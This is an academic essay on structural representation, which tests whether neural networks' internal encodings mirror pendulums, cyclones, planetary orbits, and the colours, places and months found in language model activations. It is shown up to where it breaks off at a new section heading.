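Morgan argues that simple detectors do not differ in kind from structural representations. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the relations among its positions mirror the relations among temperatures. The same is true of the neurons that fruit flies use to avoid heat. Even an oil light, which is only on or off, has a very simple structure that matches the state of the oil. Morgan sees it as the same kind of instrument as a fuel gauge, but less discriminating.

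Morgan thinks it doesn't help to require that the system use the structure. He considers the psychologist Randy Gallistel's theory the best structural theory and Fred Dretske's the best detector theory, and he thinks they are the same theory in different words. Gallistel requires causal links to sustain a homomorphism and the homomorphism to guide behaviour towards the target. On Dretske's theory, a state represents a condition if the system came to use the state because the state responds to that condition. Biological clocks, including those in plants, satisfy both theories. The Somalian cavefish has evolved for millions of years without sunlight, and its clock, which runs on a cycle of about 47 hours, satisfies neither.

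A row of greenhouses can illustrate what might be missing. Each greenhouse has a heater and a thermometer that turns the heater on when its column of alcohol falls below a mark. The heights of the columns mirror the temperatures along the row, and the heaters work because of how the thermometers respond. By Morgan's standard, the row of thermometers is a structural representation.

If we replace one thermometer with another whose column stands twice as high at any given temperature, and move its mark to match, the columns no longer have the same order as the temperatures, but every heater still comes on when it should. The relations between the columns therefore have no effect on when the heaters come on. Artiga makes the same point about a cell in crickets that fires when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. If the cell fired 100 times as fast in response to a bat as in silence,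 instead of 50 times, the cricket would escape just as often, as long as the two states stayed distinct.

But suppose we add a controller that compares neighbouring columns and, whenever one is higher than the other, opens a vent to let warm air flow to the cooler side. If we swap in the odd thermometer now, some vents will open when they shouldn't. The controller responds to a relation between the columns, and its success depends on how well that relation matches a relation between the greenhouses. The thermometers are the same as before, so whether they form a structural representation depends on what else is in the system.

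Artiga thinks Morgan and his opponents have been talking past each other because "use" can mean several things. He sets out five definitions, each adding a requirement to the one before. The table applies them to the greenhouses.

| Requirement added | Artiga's example | Separate heaters | Vents that compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correspondence explains how the system uses its states | The cricket's cell | Yes | Yes |
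| Relations between the states also contribute to success | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | No | Yes |
| Some component responds to those relations | Cells that fire in step when they stand for features of one object | No | Yes |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on its states | An insect comparing a remembered view with the present one | No | No |
| The system can work without current input | The rat's place cells | No | No |

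Two other critics, Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro, hold that structural representations and detectors differ in degree, not in kind, and Facchin took a similar position in 2021. Artiga thinks all these critics are probably right about the first definition, but that the later ones escape their objection. He raises a different problem for the later definitions. We expect a representation to stand for what is absent, so working without current input is impressive whatever makes it possible. This ability, rather than the use of structure, may therefore be what makes the rat's map such a clear example. The added requirements can also occur separately. A biological clock can keep time for days without daylight, although it is a simple detector of the time. If the requirements don't tend to occur together, a definition that combines them may not pick out a real scientific kind.

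The second of these worries seems stronger than the first. Artiga argues for the first by saying that detectors also depend on structural correspondences, so the correspondence can't be what sets the rat's map apart. But a detector depends only on each state occurring under the right condition. The relations between its states can change without harm, as they did in the greenhouses. The rat depends on the relations themselves, because its ability to plan a route in advance would be useless if the delays didn't match the distances.

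Morgan might say that the controller in the greenhouses is just another detector, which responds to differences in temperature. This is partly right, and Shea accepts that a relation between vehicles will often carry information about the relation it represents. But he describes a hypothetical case in which a new place cell becomes linked to the others without ever having responded to a location. Its connections alone would give it a place on the map, and the rat could plan a route through that place. A detector can't acquire content in this way, because it has to respond to a condition in order to represent it. The thermometers are an intermediate case, since the controller uses relations between them but each one still gets its content from its own greenhouse.

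### Usable and used

Neuroscientists and computer scientists often call a state a representation without asking whether anything uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how these fields and philosophy use the word. They separate four aspects: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it.

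Information can be easy to use without being useful. A rat looking for cheese in a maze may have detailed information about the texture of the walls, in an easily used format, but this is useless unless the rat decides to climb out. Conversely, the signals that leave the eye carry information about which objects are in view, which would be useful for many purposes but takes a good deal of further processing to extract.

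Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At the second, the information has to be useful or usable. At the third, the state has to play a causal role in what the system does. They don't rank the levels and think each suits some kinds of research.

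The disjunction problem arises at the first level. People sometimes see faces in electrical sockets, and at this level a brain area that responded to both would represent "face or socket". At the second level, we can say that the area's task is to recognise people and that it misrepresents the socket. Shea's task functions play a similar role, but he also requires some process to have given the system its task. Researchers at the second level may just assume a task.

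The two vocabularies differ most over what is usable. For Baker and colleagues, whether a format is usable depends on an assumed reader. For example, researchers may count a format as usable because a linear probe can read it, even if no later stage of the system does. Shea calls a correspondence exploitable only if the system's own processing is already sensitive to the relation between its vehicles. The difference matters for an encoder (a learned function that turns observations into internal states) whose output is not yet connected to anything. Its states might be in an excellent format for some future reader, but on Shea's definition the relations among them would not yet be part of an exploitable correspondence.

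## When a learned encoding preserves the relations of a physical system

We can ask whether an encoder's output has the structure a user would need even before anything uses it. For predicting a physical system, the most important relation is between each state and the next. An encoding can lose that relation by giving the same code to states that need different codes.

### Which states an encoding may merge

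Let y be the state of a physical system, and let F be the law that takes each state to the next, so that F(y) is the state one time step after y. An encoding e assigns an internal state e(y) to each y. The encoding supports its own law if some function G on the internal states keeps pace with F:

G(e(y)) = e(F(y)) for every y.

With G, we could run the internal states forward without looking at the system again. Such a function exists exactly when the encoding meets the following condition for all pairs of states:

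if e(y) = e(y′), then e(F(y)) = e(F(y′)).

Whenever the encoding gives two states the same code, it must also give their successors the same code. Otherwise, G would need two different outputs for the same input. When this condition holds, we can find G's output for any code by picking a state with that code and encoding its successor, since every choice gives the same answer.

Suppose a pendulum makes small swings, each taking 3 seconds there and back, and a camera photographs it every half second. Its angles might be 0, 3, 3, 0, −3 and −3 degrees, repeating. A sharp photograph shows the pendulum's angle but not its speed or direction of motion. An encoding based on a single photograph therefore gives the same code to a pendulum at 3 degrees on its way up and one at 3 degrees on its way down. Half a second later, the first is at 3 degrees again and the second is at 0, so their codes differ.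 No law can therefore predict the next code from the current code alone.

Two successive photographs are enough. For small swings without friction,

next angle = k × current angle − previous angle,

where k depends on the time between photographs and the time a swing takes. Here k is 1, so the pair (0, 3) leads to 3 and the pair (3, 3) leads to 0. If we didn't know the pendulum's length, we wouldn't know k, and two photographs would no longer do. A third would usually reveal it. For example, the angles 0, 3 and 3 fit the formula only if k is 1. But 3, 0 and −3 fit it whatever k is, because k is multiplied by zero.

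In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulated images of a pendulum, taken 0.05 seconds apart. Two models each predicted the next 20 seconds from the same pair of images. One repeatedly predicted features of the next image, and its angles were off by 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees. The other estimated the position and velocity once and then applied a learned law of mechanics, which reduced the error to 0.22 radians, or about 13 degrees. So two images can be enough, but a network may still learn a poor G from them. Both models were trained with the true positions and velocities as labels, so the result doesn't show that a network would find the state from images alone.

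The condition on merged states determines whether an encoding can be run forward, not how much of the system it keeps, so it is easy to meet trivially. An encoding that records only the energy of a frictionless pendulum merges many states, but it also merges their successors, because the energy never changes. Its law is that the code stays the same. An encoding that gives every state the same code also meets the condition, though it keeps no information about which state the system is in.

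The condition has to hold for each action someone can take on the system. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a counter that moves along a line of five positions. It can go left, right or stay, except that it can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. Suppose an encoding records only which moves are legal. It merges positions 2 and 3, because all three moves are legal at both. But a step left takes the counter from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, and positions 1 and 2 have different legal moves, so the encoding fails the condition.

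Vafa and colleagues found signs that networks trained to predict moves on such lines and in Othello merge different positions that have the same legal moves. When trained further on new tasks, the networks tended to give similar answers for those positions. Yet on the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always legal. Legal predictions despite merging are less puzzling for transformers, because they can look back over the whole sequence at each step, so their internal states don't need to support a law of their own.

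### Takens's theorem

In 1981 Floris Takens proved that a series of observations can usually replace a full view of the state. Suppose that the state has m dimensions and stays within a bounded region, that the law F is smooth and reversible, and that each observation is a single number that depends smoothly on the state. Then, for typical laws and typical ways of observing, 2m + 1 successive observations identify the state, and the map from states to lists of observations is smooth in both directions. The lists therefore follow a law too. To get the next list from the current one, we recover the state, apply F, and make the list of observations for the new state.

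A pendulum's state has two dimensions, angle and velocity, so the theorem guarantees that five observations are enough in typical cases. Some systems, including the pendulum, need fewer.

The word "typical" excludes some cases. If we photograph the same pendulum every 1.5 seconds, exactly half its period, a pendulum at 3 degrees will next appear at −3, then at 3 again, whatever its velocity, so no number of photographs will reveal the velocity. A single photograph is still enough to predict the next angle, which is always minus the current one. A measurement can therefore follow a law of its own without identifying the system's state. Changing the interval slightly would make the velocity recoverable, though with noisy photographs this might take a long series.

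The map in Takens's theorem can also bend and stretch the space of states, so states that are evenly spaced in the system may be unevenly spaced in the lists. A linear probe could therefore fail to recover a quantity that the lists determine completely.

### Different encodings with the same predictions

Suppose a network predicts perfectly using an encoding e, a law G that runs its internal states forward, and a decoder d that turns those states into observations. For any reversible relabelling T of the internal states, a second network could encode with e followed by T, decode with the inverse of T followed by d, and run its states forward by undoing T, applying G, and applying T again. Each T cancels against its inverse, so the two networks make the same predictions from every starting point. We therefore could not determine which encoding is right from any amount of data about the observations.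 Machine-learning researchers call such an encoding "not identifiable" from data alone.

The pendulum has two natural encodings of this sort. One stores angle and velocity, and the other stores the width of the swing and its phase, meaning how far through the swing the pendulum is. The law is very simple in the second encoding, because the width stays the same and the phase advances by 60 degrees with each photograph. Either encoding can be calculated from the other as long as the pendulum is swinging.

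In 2019 Francesco Locatello and others proved that a system can't learn which factors produced its data just by assuming that the factors are independent. It also needs assumptions about the model or the data. In the simplest case, two independent quantities follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are also independent and follow that curve, so a system can't tell from the data which pair is the original. Researchers can identify the factors uniquely if they assume that the data come from several environments or from known interventions. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) note in *The Perception-Physics Paradox* that such assumptions rarely hold for large collections of observations, such as satellite images.

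An arbitrary reversible relabelling preserves far less than a change of temperature scale does. It preserves which state follows which, including how long a cycle takes, but not which state lies halfway between two others. If we want an encoding to preserve relations like this last one, we have to state that as a requirement.

### A stricter definition

Yao and colleagues do this by requiring the encoding to be nearly linear. They write y for the physical state, as a list of numbers, and z for the network's representation of it, usually a longer list. The representation is structurally isomorphic to the physical system if, in every regime,

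z = Ay + ε(y),

where A is a linear map that never merges two states and ε is a small residual. A regime is a set of conditions under which the system operates, such as a particular length of pendulum or range of storm intensity. The residual may differ between regimes, but A has to be the same in all of them. In every regime, the average size of the residual must be at most some bound ε̄, and the average size of its slope must be at most δ̄. Yao and colleagues cite Swoyer and Cummins as sources for the idea that such a representation can serve as a surrogate for the system.

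If the residual were zero, the encoding would be an embedding rather than an isomorphism, because z can take values that correspond to no physical state. It would preserve midpoints and ratios of differences, as a temperature scale does. When there is a residual, the definition excludes very little unless ε̄ and δ̄ are limited in size, since almost any encoding meets it for some values of these bounds.

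Two frames of a pendulum meet this condition well if they are close together. The previous angle is then roughly the current angle minus the velocity times the time between frames. This formula is linear in the angle and the velocity, and it works for pendulums of different lengths because the length affects only the small approximation error, which goes into the residual.

The definition has three consequences. Since A never merges two states, some linear map L undoes it. Applying L to both sides of the definition gives

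Lz = y + Lε(y).

We can therefore recover the state. The decoded state Lz differs from y by Lε(y), and the average error in any regime is at most ‖L‖ε̄, where ‖L‖ is the largest factor by which L can stretch a vector. This factor can be large. For example, to decode the velocity from two frames 0.05 seconds apart, we divide the difference between the angles by 0.05, so an error of 0.01 degrees in one angle becomes an error of 0.2 degrees per second.

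Changes also match. Differentiating the last equation with respect to time, and writing J for the slope of the residual and a dot for a rate of change, gives

Lż = ẏ + LJẏ.

If the state never changes faster than K, the average error in the decoded rate of change is at most ‖L‖δ̄K. The bound on the residual's slope is necessary because a small residual can still vary quickly. For example, 0.01 × sin(1000y) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

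Finally, the decoded state nearly respects physical constraints. Suppose a constraint has the form P(y) = 0, and moving the state by a distance D never changes P by more than ΛD. Since Lz is close to y, P(Lz) is close to zero, differing from it by at most Λ‖L‖ε̄ on average. For instance, the bob of a pendulum on a 1-metre rod has a horizontal position x and a vertical position h that satisfy x² + h² − 1 = 0. If the decoded position is off by 1 centimetre, the left side is at most about 0.02 from zero.

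### Unrelated features and unusual states

Suppose a network stores a storm's central pressure as one number and the orientation of its cloud bands as another. A linear probe that reads only the first number recovers the pressure exactly, so its output also tracks every change in pressure and satisfies any constraint on pressure. All three consequences hold, yet the network violates the definition. If y is the pressure, Ay can account only for the part of z that is proportional to pressure. The residual can't account for the orientation, because it is supposed to depend only on y, and two storms with the same pressure can have different orientations. Even if the residual were allowed to include the orientation, it could be very large.

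The table applies the tests so far to one pendulum, making small swings without friction, with y as its angle and velocity.

| What the encoding stores | Supports its own law? | Linear probe recovers y? | z = Ay plus a small residual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | No | No | No |
| Two frames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | Yes | No | No |
| Width and phase of the swing | Yes | No | No |
| Two frames and the colour of the wall | Yes | Yes | No |

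The last row seems wrong, because storing the colour of the wall doesn't change what the encoding preserves about the pendulum. General vision models store many features of an image, so they would fail the definition whatever they store about storms. In their commentary, Yao and colleagues say the physical state occupies a linear subspace of the representation, which would allow for other features, but their formula doesn't. We could repair the formula by requiring only that some linear map L makes Lz equal to y plus a small error. But a linear probe measures this, so the definition would then add little to its first consequence.

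The difference between the two requirements also matters when testing whether a transformer uses a quantity. IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, describes four tests for this. One is an ordinary probe, which our storm network would pass. A stronger test, which it might fail, checks whether the quantity explains most of the variation in the network's hidden states. The strongest test is to intervene on the hidden states, as in causal abstraction, and a network could pass it regardless of what else it stored.

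Yao and colleagues also derive a theorem about interventions. Suppose something forces the physical state to a value y\*, and the system then evolves for time t. According to the theorem, the change we decode from the representation differs from the true change by at most the bound on recoverability plus t times the bound on matching change.

Those two bounds are averages over the states that occur in a regime, whereas y\* is a single state. The proof applies the averages to y\* and to every moment after it, which isn't valid. A probe might be exact for 999 of 1,000 equally common states and wrong by 50 hectopascals (hPa) for the last one. Its average error is 0.05 hPa, but it will be off by 50 hPa for any intervention that produces the last state. Interventions often produce unusual states, and if a state never occurs naturally, an average over natural states doesn't limit the probe's error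 there.

An encoding can have a small average error and still break the condition on merged states. For example, an encoding of a pendulum on a rigid rod might give a single code to every angle within half a degree of upright. The pendulum is rarely at those angles, so the average error stays small. But if we release it at rest slightly to one side of upright, it falls toward that side, and the code doesn't record which side it was.

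The theorem holds if the bounds apply to every state and not just on average. If they hold only on average, we know only that errors more than ten times the average occur in at most a tenth of cases, weighted by how common the cases are. Even in the corrected theorem, the internal states come from encoding new observations of the real system as it evolves after the intervention. The theorem therefore concerns how well we can read off what happened, not whether the network could have predicted it.

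### Reading the pressure of a cyclone

Yao and colleagues tested the consequences of their definition on tropical cyclones. Their dataset covers 3,928 storms from 1980 to 2024, of which 2,601 remained after cleaning. It pairs infrared satellite images, about 1,800 kilometres on each side, with each storm's maximum wind speed and minimum central pressure, which is lower in more intense storms. The team ran the images through general vision models, such as DINOv3 and CLIP, without changing the models' weights, and trained linear probes to predict the pressure. They then compared storms above and below 980 hPa, roughly the pressure at which an eye becomes common in the images.

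All the models did worse on the intense storms, as did nonlinear probes and models trained on video. The table gives some average errors in units of the standard deviation of pressure, which is about 20 hPa for the whole dataset.

| Model and probe | 980 hPa and above | Below 980 hPa |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, two-layer probe | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3, transformer probe | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE (video), linear probe | 0.33 | 0.43 |
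| X-CLIP (video), linear probe | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| V-JEPA 2 (video), linear probe | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Yao and colleagues compared images taken three hours apart to test whether changes in the encoding match changes in the physical system. The error in the decoded pressure change also grew with intensity, rising sharply below 920 hPa.

The test of physical constraints used the relation between pressure and wind. At the same central pressure, a storm near the equator should have stronger winds than one further away, because the Earth's rotation deflects the air less near the equator. Among intense storms in the data, the difference is about 15 knots. The models recovered the direction of the difference but underestimated its size by about 20 per cent for moderate storms and 55 per cent for intense ones. For intense storms, that would leave only about 7 of the 15 knots.

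This result may not be independent of the first one. When a regression can't predict something well, its predictions tend to fall close to the average, which shrinks the differences between groups. Poor recovery of wind speed could therefore produce much of the violation without any separate failure to represent how wind and pressure are related.

Yao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failure in DINOv3, the best of the models they tested with linear probes on still images. They measured effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary substantially. If the variances along the different directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimension is

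(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Two equal variances give an effective dimension of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. In intense storms, the effective dimension fell by about 60 per cent and the representations lay closer together. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model gives physically different storms nearly the same representation.

But each of these figures covers only storms within a narrow range of pressure. The fall therefore shows that intense storms of *similar* pressure have similar representations, but the representations could still differ widely between pressures. Better evidence comes from the direction in which the representations vary most. Position along it changes steadily with pressure among moderate storms, but much less among intense ones.

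To test whether the images contain too little information about intense storms, Yao and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, from scratch to predict pressure from the images. On intense storms it hadn't seen, its average error was 0.4 standard deviations, so the images contain usable information. They report that this error is lower than those of the linear probes on still-image models, and conclude that the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the models' failure.

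The control's error of 0.4 is hard to compare with the probes' errors because it is scaled by the standard deviation of the control's own test set, while theirs are scaled by that of the whole dataset. At face value, two of the video models did better than the control on intense storms, with errors of 0.35 and 0.33, although they saw several frames instead of one. V-JEPA 2's error is about 6.7 hPa, which the control would beat only if the standard deviation of its test set were below about 17 hPa. The control's results also cover only intense storms, so we can't tell from them whether it too does worse on those than on moderate ones.

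Forecasters themselves often estimate central pressure from infrared images, commonly by the Dvorak technique, which compares the temperature of the eye with that of the surrounding cloud. Where the recorded pressures come from such estimates, a network trained on them may be learning the forecasters' rule.

The experiment gives good evidence that pressure is harder to read linearly from these models when storms are intense. It can't show whether the models preserve a cyclone's law of succession, because pressure and wind don't determine what a cyclone will do next. Two storms at 950 hPa with the same wind speed may develop very differently if one is over warm water and the other is about to reach land. A perfect encoding of only pressure and wind would give both storms the same state, so that state couldn't determine the next one.

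### Networks trained on planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because physicists know both the state of the system and the law that governs it. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics would need few examples to do this. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for formulas that fitted those predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

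Some later work accepts this result. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls it the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation, and warns that studying how a model works is not the same as studying the world.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned. In a replication, they compared several ways of extracting the force from the same kind of network, and tested each on simulated systems unlike those in the training data.

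| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on the unchanged network | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the network, while its mass was as easy to read as before. Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have already encoded a quantity when it hadn't. In simulations of exploding stars, the original models predicted badly and linear probes found almost nothing, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the model learned the quantity during the test.

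So the force was much easier to read from the original network than from the positions it received, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had learned nothing about mechanics. But Internò and colleagues tested whether the force is linearly present in the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses the physical state when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that several descriptions of the state can be recoverable from a network that may use only one of them, and that a probe can't distinguish between them. The narrow-data explanation also fits their test on our solar system better than their larger tests on many simulated ones.

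*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why the network trained by Vafa and colleagues failed to learn Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of 0.86, and this error blurs distances on which the force depends.

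Liu and colleagues therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks more robust. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). With a hundred, the probe recovered the shape almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). They call the first network Newtonian, since Newton explained orbits by forces, and the second Keplerian, since Kepler described them as ellipses.

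This looks like the case of the pendulum's two encodings. A planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa. For a single planet and a fixed star, each encoding supports its own law and gives the same predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Which encoding the network learned depended on how much history it could use. Liu and colleagues regard the Newtonian network as closer to real understanding because it might cope with situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, since a passing star would change the ellipse but not the law of force. But they offer it as speculation, and in their tests the networks with longer histories predicted better.

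Being able to read the force from a network's internal state also doesn't show that the network encodes the whole state of the system. Liu and colleagues used the same star throughout, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A network that ignored velocity could still encode the force perfectly, but like the single photograph of the pendulum, its encoding would not contain enough information to predict the motion.

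*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model that learned from simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. The frequencies of its internal states varied with orbit size with an exponent of −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. This is impressive as a check on accuracy, but it is little evidence about which encoding the model uses. An orbit keeps the same period under any reversible relabelling of its states, so even a badly scrambled encoding could have the same frequencies.

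Christou and colleagues trained orbit-predicting transformers to output angular momentum as well as the next position. The forecasts improved even though the networks didn't use the angular momentum output when forecasting, which suggests that learning to encode a physical quantity can help a network predict. They also found that a better readout of a physical quantity doesn't necessarily improve long-range forecasts.

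### A less demanding condition

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a lower standard than Yao and colleagues do. Freeborn holds that a system understands a property of a target if part of the system is an adequate model of the target and that model tracks the property without merely memorising examples. Stable "bridge principles" must also connect the model's terms to the target's, and the system must be able to use the model to derive facts about the property. The internal model must be one that "mirrors, preserves, or tracks" the relevant patterns in the target.

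This requires something like a homomorphism for the relations that bear on one property. The map doesn't have to be linear, keep every state distinct, or work equally well in all regimes. Only part of the network has to be a model, so a network that encodes both a pendulum and the colour of the wall can qualify. An encoding of the pendulum's energy alone can also qualify for some properties. The energy determines how high the pendulum will swing but not when it will reach the top, and Freeborn's account allows a system to understand the height without understanding the timing.

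Requiring only a homomorphism would be too weak, since an encoding that gives every state the same code can be one. Freeborn's other conditions exclude this encoding because nobody could derive anything about the pendulum from it. They also exclude a lookup table of past observations because it doesn't compress the data. The requirement that the system use its model is close to Shea's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence, but Freeborn requires successful derivation, while Shea requires a history of success at a task.

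Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, with the history of astronomy as an example. Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars a short time ahead by interpolating between observations. Kepler could derive its positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force. On this view, Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network has some understanding of orbits, but less than a network that derived the ellipses from the force would have. Freeborn suggests that deep networks typically have "fractured" understanding, in pieces that each work in a limited range and don't combine into a few general principles. The five formulas that Vafa and colleagues found would fit that description, unless fine-tuning created them.

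The lower standard has a drawback for anyone who wants to rely on a network, because a vision model that tracks pressure well in moderate storms can count as understanding it to some degree even if it does badly in the most destructive ones. Yao and colleagues' definition rules this out by requiring the same linear map to work in every regime.

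## What the internal states of text-trained models stand for

The networks trained on orbits and cyclones received positions or images of those systems, but a language model trained only on text learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in documents that people have written. Researchers have nonetheless found that the internal states of such models mirror relations among colours, places and dates. If a model's states for "Paris", "Lyon" and "Tokyo" are arranged roughly as the cities are on the globe, they might stand for the cities, or only for patterns in how people use the three names.

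*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) supports the second answer with a well-known thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has no experience of the things the messages mention, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but Bender and Koller hold that it doesn't understand them, because it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. They think the same is true of a language model trained only on text.

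Bender and Koller's argument is about understanding language, but it raises the same problem for what internal states stand for. It is strongest if a state can be about coconuts only through causal contact with coconuts. A structural theory seems to avoid this problem, since the octopus's states could share a structure with things it has never encountered. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) notes that Anders Søgaard has answered Bender and Koller in this way, but Williams thinks the structural theory faces its own version of the problem.

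### Colours, places and capitals

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared language models with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which colours that look more different are farther apart. They took 18 common colour terms and tested whether terms for colours that look alike also produce similar activations. With the terms placed in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA had rank correlations with CIELAB of 0.23 to 0.26. A correlation of 0.25 means the model's ordering matches CIELAB's in about five comparisons out of eight, for example on whether violet is closer to purple than to olive. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23.

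In a second test, Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map from activations to colour coordinates. Its selectivity was 0.74 to 0.78 for the best layers of the same two models, but counts of which words occur together gave 0.70 to 0.72. They represented each of the 330 target colour chips by averaging the vectors for the terms that 51 people had used to name it. If 40 people called a chip "blue" and 11 called it "turquoise", its vector was 40/51 of the "blue" vector plus 11/51 of the "turquoise" vector. A linear map can recover those proportions with almost any 18 long vectors for the terms, even random ones, and the proportions contain a lot of information about the chip's colour. Much of the score could therefore come from how people named the chips they saw, rather than from what the models learned.

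Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other names, through pretrained Llama-2 models. They trained linear probes on the models' internal activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a person's year of death. On names the probes hadn't seen, R² for the largest model was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

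Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could produce a map even if the model did not contain one. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country during its own training and put Paris, Lyon and Nice at the same point in the middle of France. To check this, they left a whole country out of the probe's training and tested the probe on it. For the largest model, the probe's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot, and they considered this weak evidence that the model stores more than country membership.

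*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that in simpler models, which represent each word as a vector, subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives roughly the vector for "Rome". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a similar addition inside GPT2-Medium. When this model answers a question about Poland's capital, a late layer adds a vector to its running state, and the leading prediction changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". After they extracted this vector and inserted it while the model was reading a meaningless repeated string, "table mug free China", the leading prediction became "Beijing".

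Across a dataset of 248 countries and territories, the method made the right capital the model's top prediction in only 21.3 per cent of cases, and it had no real effect in about 37 per cent. For Armenia, the model predicted Vienna. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that texts seldom mention. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples in ordinary sentences. In one, a similar vector led the model GPT-J to continue a remark about visiting Belarus with "Minsk".

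### How much of the map is already in the words

Fixed word vectors, which summarise which other words a word tends to occur with, had nearly matched the language models on colour. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried the same comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and people, averaging the vectors for the words in each name. A second set of vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, could also distinguish places that share a name. The table covers only the names that had an article vector. Its last column shows how well each method orders places from north to south within a country, where 1 would be perfect.

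| Source of the vectors | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death, R² | Order within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| One vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.36 |

A predictor given only each place's country reaches an R² of 0.96 or more, so the high R² values are less impressive than they look. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training, every method did worse on those continents than a constant guess at the average position. This test is harder than leaving out one country, because a probe can place a single missing country by its resemblance to its neighbours.

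Llama-2's median error is still less than a third of that of the article vectors, even though each article vector was already matched to the right place. Barenholtz concludes that decoding a map from language models' activations isn't enough to show that they have models of the world, not that they lack them.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why words contain such maps at all. Their simplest case is the months, which form a circle in the activations of many models. How often two months occur near each other in text, allowing for how common each one is, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Simple word-vector models learn vectors whose dot products approximate these frequencies. Suppose we place month number n on a circle:

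v(n) = (cos 30n°, sin 30n°).

The dot product of the vectors for months m and n is then

cos 30m° cos 30n° + sin 30m° sin 30n° = cos 30(m − n)°,

which depends only on the interval between them. January and March get 0.5, and so do June and August. A circle therefore fits the statistics, and the full theory adds smaller, faster waves to it. Similar reasoning predicts a curved line for historical years and a curved sheet for places.

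Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, and the circle remained because the use of many other words depends on the season. For example, "ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to recover the order of the months.

Both sides can use this result. A sceptic can point out that word counts explain the circle, so we don't need to suppose the model has learned anything about the year itself. But the counts have this pattern because the year has seasons and people ski in winter, so the seasons are part of the explanation too. We can't tell from either point what the model does with the circle.

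### Whether the model uses the match

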